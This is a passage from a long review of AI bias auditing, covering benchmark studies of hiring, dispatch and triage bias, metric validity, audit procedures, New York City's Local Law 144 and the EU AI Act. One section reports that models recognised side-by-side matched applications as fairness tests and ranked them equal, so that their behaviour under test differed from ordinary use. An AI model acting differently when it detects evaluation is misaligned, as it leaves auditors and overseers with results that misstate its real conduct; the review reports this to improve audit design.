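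Guey and colleagues also write that bias changes direction between languages, but this finding is weaker than the change in size. When they averaged across models, the direction changed in only three of the 15 scenarios. It stayed the same in nine, and the remaining three showed no bias in either language.

The direction of the effect varied more from one scenario to another. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority of the English call by an average of 0.385 levels. When a man loitered near a monument, such signs lowered it by an average of 0.233 levels, mainly because a few models lowered it sharply.

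These numbers don't show who is harmed. A higher priority for the abandoned bag could send armed officers to an innocent man sooner. In another English scenario, a caller reported that someone had followed them home, and describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels, which could leave the caller waiting longer for help. Guey and colleagues don't determine the correct priority for any call, so an auditor would need a separate hypothesis about who is harmed in each scenario before interpreting a gap.

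The calls were fictional and no dispatcher reviewed the answers, so the study doesn't measure what would happen in a real control room. The 30 runs used ten combinations of opening and closing phrases three times each, with the models set to minimise randomness. The repeats add little information, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

### Expected harms in ECHO

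Tests like these reveal a behaviour, and someone then has to work out the harm. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) start earlier, with the source of a bias, and ask people what harm they would expect from it. They observe that research on sources of bias remains largely disconnected from lists of AI harms.

They applied the method to hiring and to the diagnosis of disease, using five sources of bias:

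- **Representation:** the training data leave out or under-represent some groups.
- **Measurement:** the system relies on a poor stand-in for what it is meant to assess.
- **Algorithmic:** choices in the design of the model produce uneven errors.
- **Evaluation:** the test data or measures don't suit the people the system will serve.
- **Deployment:** people use the system in a way its designers didn't intend.

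In hiring, the researchers considered applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company. They used GPT-4 to suggest the roles and ChatGPT-4 to help write short scenarios, which they then refined. The participants were 251 students from two European universities, mostly studying computer science or related subjects. After a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list based on the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions about every scenario.

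Tantalaki and colleagues arranged the answers in a grid with people in the rows and sources of bias in the columns. Each cell contains the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. For job applicants, 72% of respondents linked evaluation bias to a lost opportunity, and 58% linked representation bias to the same harm. For marginalised groups of applicants, 56% linked evaluation bias to "reifying categories", which means treating social categories as fixed and natural.

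A grid like this could help the retail chain write its harm hypothesis, because it names the people affected and connects them to a possible cause. It leaves out the tool's behaviour that links the cause to the harm. "Measurement bias" might lead the chain to ask whether the tool treats unbroken employment as a stand-in for ability, but the chain would still have to check whether childcare breaks lower the scores.

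The statistical evidence linking particular sources of bias to particular harms is weak. Each scenario drew only about 16 responses. The researchers ran eight tests, one for each role in hiring and diagnosis, to see whether people chose different harms for different sources of bias. Only one result, for groups of patients, was significant at the 0.05 level. Four more fell between 0.05 and 0.10, and the researchers treat these as tentative.

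Tantalaki and colleagues then looked for combinations that respondents chose unusually often in those five cases, and highlighted 23 out of 205. At the threshold they used, chance would produce roughly ten. One of the 23 links deployment bias in hiring to violence against applicants, although none of the scenarios depicted violence. They suggest that some participants misunderstood the category.

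The method can also understate an important harm, because it highlights harms that people associate with one source of bias more than with the others. Respondents chose lost opportunities for applicants for most sources, so that harm didn't stand out for any of them, even though it is the obvious harm in hiring.

ECHO collects expectations of harm rather than observations of it. Students may know what applying for a job is like, but few have run a recruitment department. The researchers also did not analyse ChatGPT-4's answers separately from the students'. The retail chain could repeat the exercise with its own recruiters and with parents returning to work. Their answers would help it decide what to test, but to learn whether women were losing interviews, it would need the applications, the scores and the list of people it invited.

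## From harm to metric: why a score can mislead

Once the retail chain has written down that qualified women lose interviews over childcare breaks, it needs a number that would differ if the claim were false. A measurement is valid if it captures what people take it to show, and reliable if repeating it gives a similar result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

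Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their account of validity on the social sciences. People start with a broad idea, such as unfair treatment of mothers. They narrow it to an explicit definition of something observable, such as fewer interviews for qualified applicants with a childcare break. Then they build instruments (test applications, scoring rules, formulas) and use them to take measurements. They could choose a poor definition, or a good definition and the wrong formula. Separating the definition from the instruments lets applicants and recruiters argue about the definition even if they can't judge the formula.

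Three kinds of evidence about validity matter most for bias scores:

- **Content validity:** the test cases cover the relevant ground.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** the scores agree with other tests of the same thing, and agree less with tests of different things.
- **Predictive validity:** the scores predict what happens later, such as who gets an interview.

Wallach and colleagues add that a test backed by good evidence in one context may be invalid in another, so people have to recheck its validity whenever they reuse it.

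### Average scores and lost interviews

Many bias audits compare the average scores of two groups. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether that comparison predicts who gets selected, in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* They had ten language models, all since superseded, score CVs for four jobs. Each pool of candidates had one person from each of eight groups, with names that signalled gender and race. They simulated many rounds in which only the top-scoring candidates got through, and checked how closely each bias measure tracked the resulting gaps between groups. They repeated the test with essays by native and non-native English speakers.

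| Correlation with the gap in selection rates | CVs, all candidates | CVs, qualified candidates | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average score gap was almost useless for CVs and fairly good for essays. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the essay scores were more evenly spread, while the CV scores included more extreme values.

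An average score can mislead. In an invented example, five applicants with a childcare break each score 70, and five without one score 90, 90, 60, 55 and 55. Both groups average 70, but if recruiters interview the top two applicants, nobody with a break gets an interview.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation. It pairs each candidate in one group with each candidate in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs the first group loses from the share it wins. But in the invented example, the applicants with a break win 15 of the 25 pairs, so by this measure the tool would seem to favour them. The measure did well in the study's small pools, but an employer with different scores or a different cut-off could get a worse result. Comparing interview rates at the cut-off recruiters actually use is safer. The study also simulated its selection gaps from the models' scores,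 so the gaps leave out anything recruiters might do.

In later work on hiring, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applied nine measures to one system that ranks applicants. Seven, including the impact ratio and equal opportunity, flagged none of the altered CVs. A measure of how stable the ranking was flagged one type of alteration, and a measure of ranking quality raised three flags. One of those three was for the unaltered CVs, so it had nothing to do with demographics. This is modest evidence of hidden bias, but it shows that the choice of measure can decide whether an audit finds a problem.

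*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used real data from the assessment company pymetrics. The selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, the lowest of the four groups reported. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. According to the study, such totals can conceal differences between jobs. If a system recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall selection rates for men and women could still match. The retail chain would need a separate figure for store managers.

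### What a BBQ score measures

Developers often report scores on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark in Anthropic's system card, as evidence about bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Two valid tests of the same thing should produce similar rankings, but rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated subject were often only weakly correlated. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings from reasoning tests than from other bias tests, so a high score may mostly reflect careful reading. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure reported in recent commercial releases.

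BBQ also has a separate bias score. For ambiguous questions, the official formula multiplies the model's lean towards stereotypes by the share of questions it got wrong. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) points out that a model which almost always declines to answer will therefore seem unbiased, even if its few real answers follow stereotypes. If Anthropic used this formula, a model that got 100% of the ambiguous questions right was almost guaranteed a score close to zero.

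The formula is reasonable if the worry is how often users see a stereotyped answer, but the screening tool can't decline to answer.

### One model and four kinds of prompt

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, kept the model fixed and varied the test. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write about a man or woman who was Christian or Muslim and worked, or wanted to work, as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. They used four kinds of request, or prompt families: a job applicant's profile, a story, a bullet-point account of an incident at work, and a personnel memo assessing the person for a job. With five wordings of each, two randomness settings and five runs per combination, they generated 3,200 texts.

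Software flagged every text that contained any of 12 words, such as "submissive", "emotional" or "quiet". The table gives the share of flagged texts for each slice.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Slices above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | **0.065** | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Story | 0.210 | **0.230** | 0.185 | 0.135 | 4 |
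| Workplace incident | 0.040 | **0.130** | 0.015 | 0.060 | 2 |
| Personnel memo | 0.005 | **0.040** | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0 |

Bold marks the worst slice in each row. If the rule is to raise an alarm whenever any slice exceeds 5%, an auditor who asked only for stories would flag all four groups, while one who asked only for memos would clear the same model.

Some of these differences are small. Each figure comes from 200 texts, and the worst slice had 13 flagged texts among the profiles and 8 among the memos, so a difference of five texts is enough for the profiles to raise an alarm while the memos pass. The difference between stories (46 flagged texts) and memos is much harder to attribute to chance. Even the memos would fail at the lower randomness setting, where 7 of 100 texts about Muslim men were flagged.

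The researchers also held the prompts fixed and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The worst-slice rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. They argue that chance alone can change the verdict when a result is close to the limit. That would be true of a 10% limit, but their limit was 5%, so every seed gave the same verdict.

The word list is a bigger problem. A story that mentions a quiet office counts as stereotyped, and stories contain more emotion and description than memos. All four groups had high rates in stories, so part of the increase probably comes from the genre and not from bias. The experiment shows that an auditor can get opposite verdicts by choosing different prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the model's bias changes that much. Vladimirova and colleagues also exclude allocational harms, so even the memo results don't show who would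 get the job.

Chance also affects tests of decisions. *Instability Floors* (2026) proposes reporting how often a decision changes when the tester reruns the same prompt. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), earlier work on clinical decisions found that this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. If the screening tool changed 8% of its decisions when a tester added a childcare break and 8% when the tester changed nothing, the total would not be evidence of bias. The tester should still check the direction of the changes. Random changes should go both ways, so if nearly all of them went against applicants with a break, the tester would need to explain that pattern.

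### Ten tests on ten models

Buyers may want to know which of several models is least biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing tests can answer that. William Guey, who led the police dispatch study, worked with a different team to rebuild ten tests of gender bias about occupations and run them on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests had 268 questions in total, and each model answered every question three times.

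BBQ and another test, BiasAsker, could barely separate the models, which nearly always gave neutral answers. The other eight tests all detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07, while random rankings averaged 0.12 (p = 0.83).

The tests differed even on which sex the models favour. In the table, positive scores indicate a lean towards men or male stereotypes, and negative scores a lean towards women.

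| Test | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes descriptions of people | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rates opinions about work | +0.19 |
| Hiring probe | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

Models leaned towards male stereotypes when they wrote freely and towards women when they had to choose. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar split for GPT-5.4-mini, which would get opposite results on a decision task and a sentence-completion task. So for the retail chain, a test of the tool's written summaries can't replace a test of its ranking, or vice versa.

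The rankings might disagree because the tests measure different things, or because these ten models are too alike to rank. Guey and colleagues checked by adding six weaker models. Some tests became more consistent with themselves, with the reliability of Marked Personas, for example, rising from 0.39 to 0.71. But agreement between tests stayed at chance level, even among the six weaker models alone. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things, which fits the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found across many more models.

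That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Most of the tests had low reliability, and tests with rankings that can't be reproduced are unlikely to agree with each other. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement. The researchers also rebuilt the tests and have not yet checked their versions against the originals.

"Eight of ten detect bias" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. Guey and colleagues averaged the size of each model's score, ignoring its sign, so the result would be above zero even if every score were noise. The five tests in the table give better evidence, because their direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples. One of the other three, Discrim-Eval, had an average score of 0.00.

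More questions would make each test more reliable. A standard formula gives the number needed to raise a test's reliability from r to a target t:

questions needed = current questions × t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring probe would need about 38 questions instead of 12, Marked Personas 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These are rough estimates because the researchers could not measure the current reliabilities precisely. Making the tests longer would not help two of them agree if they measure different things.

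Refusals complicate the ranking further. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the gender version of the hiring probe, so it had no score and could not be ranked, although declining may well have been the right response. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals separately.

### Hiring, lending and triage

Researchers who send models fictitious job applications have reported bias in both directions. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a study of charitable aid, suggested one reason. Models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

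Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each area from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models do when they act on someone's behalf, and paired each with 40 names that signal race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

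The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three areas, four groups and three formats. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for multiple comparisons. None of the 36 was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on the five-point scale, about half the gap in the aid study.

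A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less, which is about the size of the effects in dispute. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the aid study, but they could not do so in lending or triage. They used only names to signal race and gender, and they warn against treating the result as a certificate of fairness.

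The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as the names did. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The uncertainty is too great to say which effect is larger, so the data don't support the abstract's claim that verdicts reflect the audit's construction "more than demographic bias". An auditor still has to rotate the order, or a group that is listed first more often will seem to be favoured.

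When the researchers showed the models four applications side by side, identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Asked about the purpose, the models described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias, but they never described applications shown singly that way. If the retail chain uses matched applications, it should therefore submit them separately or mix them with applications from candidates of varying quality.

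The researchers also caught a mistake in their own schedule, which had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, one reworded version of the instructions seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. The penalty disappeared once the researchers compared the same applications.

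### How many prompts a stable score needs

Rewording made no detectable difference in that study, but it did in another. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) put 200 statements containing stereotypes to eight models and asked in five equivalent ways whether the model agreed. The model changed its answer at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement. Some of that is ordinary noise, since asking the identical question three times changed 6.3% of answers, while three different wordings changed 10.5% on average.

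Changing the task had a larger effect on comparisons between models. When the researchers presented the same statements in four test formats, nine of the 28 pairs among the eight models changed order at least once.

Gan and colleagues then asked how best to use 200 responses per model. They calculated a reference score for each model from 360 prompt templates, which fall into 18 conditions. A condition might assign the model a role, such as policy maker, or set a tone, such as scepticism. They then drew thousands of small audits from the same data and measured how far each audit's score was from the reference score.

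| Conditions covered with 200 responses | Average error (percentage points) | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.28 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.80 | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.85 | 5.7% |

An auditor who put all 200 statements through one template would be off by more than ten points on average. Using 18 templates, one from each condition, cut the error to under two points without requiring more responses. Picking combinations of template and statement at random did equally well, with an error of 1.86 points and 4.8% of pairs in the wrong order, so varying the templates matters more than having a sophisticated sampling plan.

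Eighteen does not apply to every case, because the reference is an average over the templates that Gan and colleagues wrote. They weighted every condition equally, regardless of how often real users write that way. Such an average suits a claim about a general-purpose model, but what a test needs to vary depends on how the model is deployed. The screening tool probably sends the model the same instructions every time, so testing it with a sceptical policy maker's prompts would add nothing. The chain should use the tool's own prompt and spend its 200 responses on varied applications.

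### Test choices that belong on the record

Each choice in the table can change a verdict, so an outsider needs to know how the tester made it.

| What to record | What a reader could not judge without it |
|---|---|
| How the number relates to the harm, including the real cut-off | Whether it concerns lost interviews or only average scores |
| System version, instructions and randomness settings | Whether the result applies to the product in use |
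| All prompts and test applications, and how the tester chose them | Whether another reasonable set would reverse the verdict |
| How the tester signalled each group, and which applications each group received | Whether the groups also differed in quality |
| Task format and order of candidates | Whether the format or list position explains the gap |
| Number of reruns, and how often the answer changed | Whether the gap is larger than the noise |
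| Refusals, ties and unusable answers | Whether the score leaves out part of the system's behaviour |
| Word list, formula or judging model | What counted as bias |
| Results for each slice, with uncertainty and the smallest detectable gap | Whether "no difference" means fair or merely undetected |
| Alarm limit and planned comparisons, with the date of the decision | Whether the tester picked them after seeing the results |

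Which group a system favours can even depend on the model version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in CV screening changed direction between generations of models.

### Better records or less reliance on scores

Vladimirova and colleagues see unstable results mainly as a documentation problem, and propose a reporting template called a Fairness Card. If the prompts, settings and word list were on record, two auditors who disagreed about Qwen could quickly find out why. Vohra and Ravikiran's mistake supports this view. They could trace the false penalty because they knew which application was paired with each name. A report that gave only the final gap would have made the penalty look like discrimination.

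The argument against relying on scores is that documenting an irrelevant measure doesn't make it relevant. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) criticises hiring audits on similar grounds, because they often report which groups a model associates with particular jobs without establishing any effect on decisions. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that even with full disclosure, a vendor can try several kinds of prompt and publish the one that gives the most flattering result. A dated plan makes this harder, but only if someone checks the date.

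The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a score. Guey and colleagues' results are a reason not to choose between similar vendors based on one small benchmark, however well documented, but they don't rule out measuring a specific harm in a specific system. The retail chain can still compare interview rates if it has enough applications to detect a gap that would matter. If it can't collect that many, it should record the result as inconclusive.

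## What audits and laws require to be written down

The retail chain will probably record its test choices only if someone requires it to, such as an internal audit team, a city, or a national regulator. Each asks for different documents.

### Five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for employees to audit their own company's product before launch. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages, and describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They illustrate it with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and software that screens for child abuse.

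| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and look at similar products | The product team's requirements and ethical principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the system, interview them and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, interview findings, an overview of the system |
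| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | A checklist, model cards, and datasheets describing the data |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that matter most | Test results, and a chart rating each risk high, mid or low |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on the launch | A final risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems, a design history file and a summary report |

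Model cards come in at the third stage, after the auditors have written down who is likely to be affected and how the product might fail. If a card is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or tell the product team to write one.

The photo booth uses the smile detector from Mitchell and colleagues' original model card. The auditors learn from the card not to use it for detecting emotions, and from the datasheet that 77.8% of the people in the dataset's photos are 45 or younger, which may be why the detector did badly on older men. But neither document is about photo booths. The auditors identify the main harm at the mapping stage, by thinking about the booth itself. It will fail customers who express themselves differently, such as some autistic people or people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

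At the mapping stage the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the effects of each. They use the list to decide what to test, which links harms to tests in a way that model cards and risk catalogues do not. An auditor of the screening tool could list "scores fall after a childcare break, so qualified women lose interviews" and then test it with matched applications.

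The procedure still doesn't specify how to interpret the result. Raji and colleagues leave open how close to parity a system's performance across groups has to be. They suggest that people could develop limits like those in safety engineering, where a risk below a set threshold counts as tolerable. With the child abuse detection software, a false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so they think the company might have to cancel that project.

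Both clients are imaginary, so the paper offers no evidence that a real company would cancel anything. The audit also takes place before launch, when nobody can observe how far down the list recruiters read. Raji and colleagues want auditors to anticipate gaps between the designers' idea of a system and its actual use, but the chain would have to check those predictions after launch.

### What New York City makes employers publish

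In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent audit less than a year old, post a summary of it online, and notify candidates.

The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The public summary must include:

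- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two;
- the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate.

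The employer doesn't have to publish a harm hypothesis, name the job, or describe what recruiters do with the output. Local Law 144 prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio but not how to interpret it, and it sets no pass mark. In one of the department's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

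The calculation can miss the harm, just as a comparison of average scores can. If a tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retail chain, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but if recruiters interview only the top 20 applicants, all 20 could be men. Even an auditor who used actual interview rates wouldn't have to report a separate rate for women with a childcare break.

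Whether this law covers a tool depends on its deployment context, which the employer doesn't have to publish. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The tool is probably covered if the chain's recruiters stop reading after the first page of the ranking, but it may not be if they read every application. The chain makes that judgment itself and doesn't have to tell anyone, so an outsider can't see the fact that determines whether there will be an audit.

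*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, some may have decided that theirs isn't covered, and others may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, which lets researchers count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The study also describes a reason not to post an audit, which is that a low impact ratio may invite a discrimination case that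 could cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so this took six people hundreds of hours. They ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of the 116 audits |
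|---|---|
| No identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job role, which the law doesn't require | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula rules out | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The last figure seems to contradict *Null Compliance*, which found that nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is partly because one audit contains many ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues counted an audit if even one of them was low. Some groups are also very small. In another of the city's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women are selected, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

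Missing data are a more serious problem. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the unknown applicants could move each group's selection rate. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants are unknown, then:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In the city's example with the 17 women, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but there are also 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The lower limit is the ratio if all 250 were Black and rejected, and the upper limit is the ratio if all 250 were Black and selected.

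Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure is 28%. Either way, the ratios, some printed to three decimal places, are much less certain than they look.

The data behind a posted audit may not come mainly from the employer that posted it. The city lets several employers pool their data if each one either contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like identical results in audits of HireVue's hiring software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from a given employer. Auditors can use invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some of these auditors produced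 the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so a job seeker can't learn anything about the tool from the results.

New York City requires data from the tool's actual use when there is enough of it, but it sets no time range and doesn't require applicants from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) are right about those two gaps, but they go too far in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* when they complain that companies could use any dataset, from anywhere and any period. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in stricter rules. Because auditors depend on the data their clients supply, the two also propose that regulators rerun a small random sample of audited systems with the developers and auditors present, which would help any outside reviewer.

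### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

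The department relied on complaints, and few were likely to arrive. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also have to know that software was involved in the decision before they can complain about it, and they may never find out if the employer has decided that its tool isn't covered.

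The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could show much that the published summary omits, including how recruiters use a ranking.

Enforcement seems to be getting tougher, which should produce more audits with fewer blanks. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under its commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

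### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires far more documentation than Local Law 144. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must produce most of the documentation. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the retail chain. The table summarises three duties as the EU adopted them in 2024.

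| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Where the data came from, how the provider prepared them, what gaps they have, and a search for biases likely to lead to discrimination, with steps to correct them |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | Intended purpose and version; accuracy for the groups on which people will use the system; foreseeable risks of discrimination; the metrics and why they are appropriate; dated and signed test reports |
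| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | The process in which the deployer uses the system, how long and how often; the groups likely to be affected; the specific risks of harm to them; human oversight; what happens if the harm occurs |

Together, these duties touch on all four parts of the record. Annex IV covers bias manifestations, since the provider must report accuracy for particular groups, and it names metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts". Article 27 covers the deployment context. It also comes closer to a harm hypothesis than anything in Local Law 144, because the deployer must connect specific harms to specific groups in its own setting.

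A private retail chain hiring store managers would not have to do the assessment, because it isn't in any of the categories under Article 27, but a city council using the same tool to hire clerks would. For the chain, the only required account of possible discrimination would be the vendor's. That account is written for the tool's intended purpose, and the vendor may not know that recruiters stop after the first page.

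Even where both documents exist, the Act doesn't require anyone to match a harm in the deployer's assessment with a number in the provider's file. The provider must explain why its metrics suit the system. But a vendor could justify comparing accuracy for men and women, and the council could write that parents returning to work may lose interviews, without either of them testing whether that happens. These articles set no numerical limit on differences between groups. An outside reviewer might also struggle to get the technical file, which the provider prepares for the authorities, not the public.

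Davis and colleagues find that the Act gives little guidance on where in a system audits should take place, who should be involved and which qualities they should assess. They add that it is unclear how much a company can modify someone else's AI before taking on legal obligations. That uncertainty would affect a chain that customised its vendor's tool.

None of these three duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply to hiring tools and other high-risk uses listed in the Act from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules from August 2, 2028. Until December 2, 2027, an auditor who wants an Annex IV file for a hiring tool will have to ask the vendor to share it voluntarily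 or require it by contract.

### Outside auditors for six US companies

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

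Neither deadline is for a reporting format. An auditor could be in place a month before the standards for the controls it may have to examine, and the commitment to hire one doesn't specify what the auditor will publish or whether the audit will cover bias.

### Twenty frontier evaluation reports and 21 frameworks

Testers tend to leave information out of their reports when nobody prescribes a format. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 earlier reports on the most capable models, written by developers such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI and by outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They scored each report on the nine parts of their audit card, giving 0 for absent information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The overall average was 0.86.

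| Information in the report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how the auditors were chosen and paid) | 0.15 |

Testers described their tests fairly well but their own position poorly. No report scored 2 for access or integrity. Seven mentioned the auditors' access or resources. Three had something on integrity, mostly about the contracts of people hired to provide a human baseline rather than about the auditing team. No report gave conditions under which its findings would expire.

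These omissions would matter in a bias audit. A reader would interpret "no difference found" differently if the auditor of the screening tool could test only a demonstration version, or if the vendor had chosen the auditor from several candidates after seeing their draft results.

Reporting quality varied even within one company. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, and 1.44 was the highest score overall. One report from Mistral and one from DeepSeek had the lowest score, 0.22.

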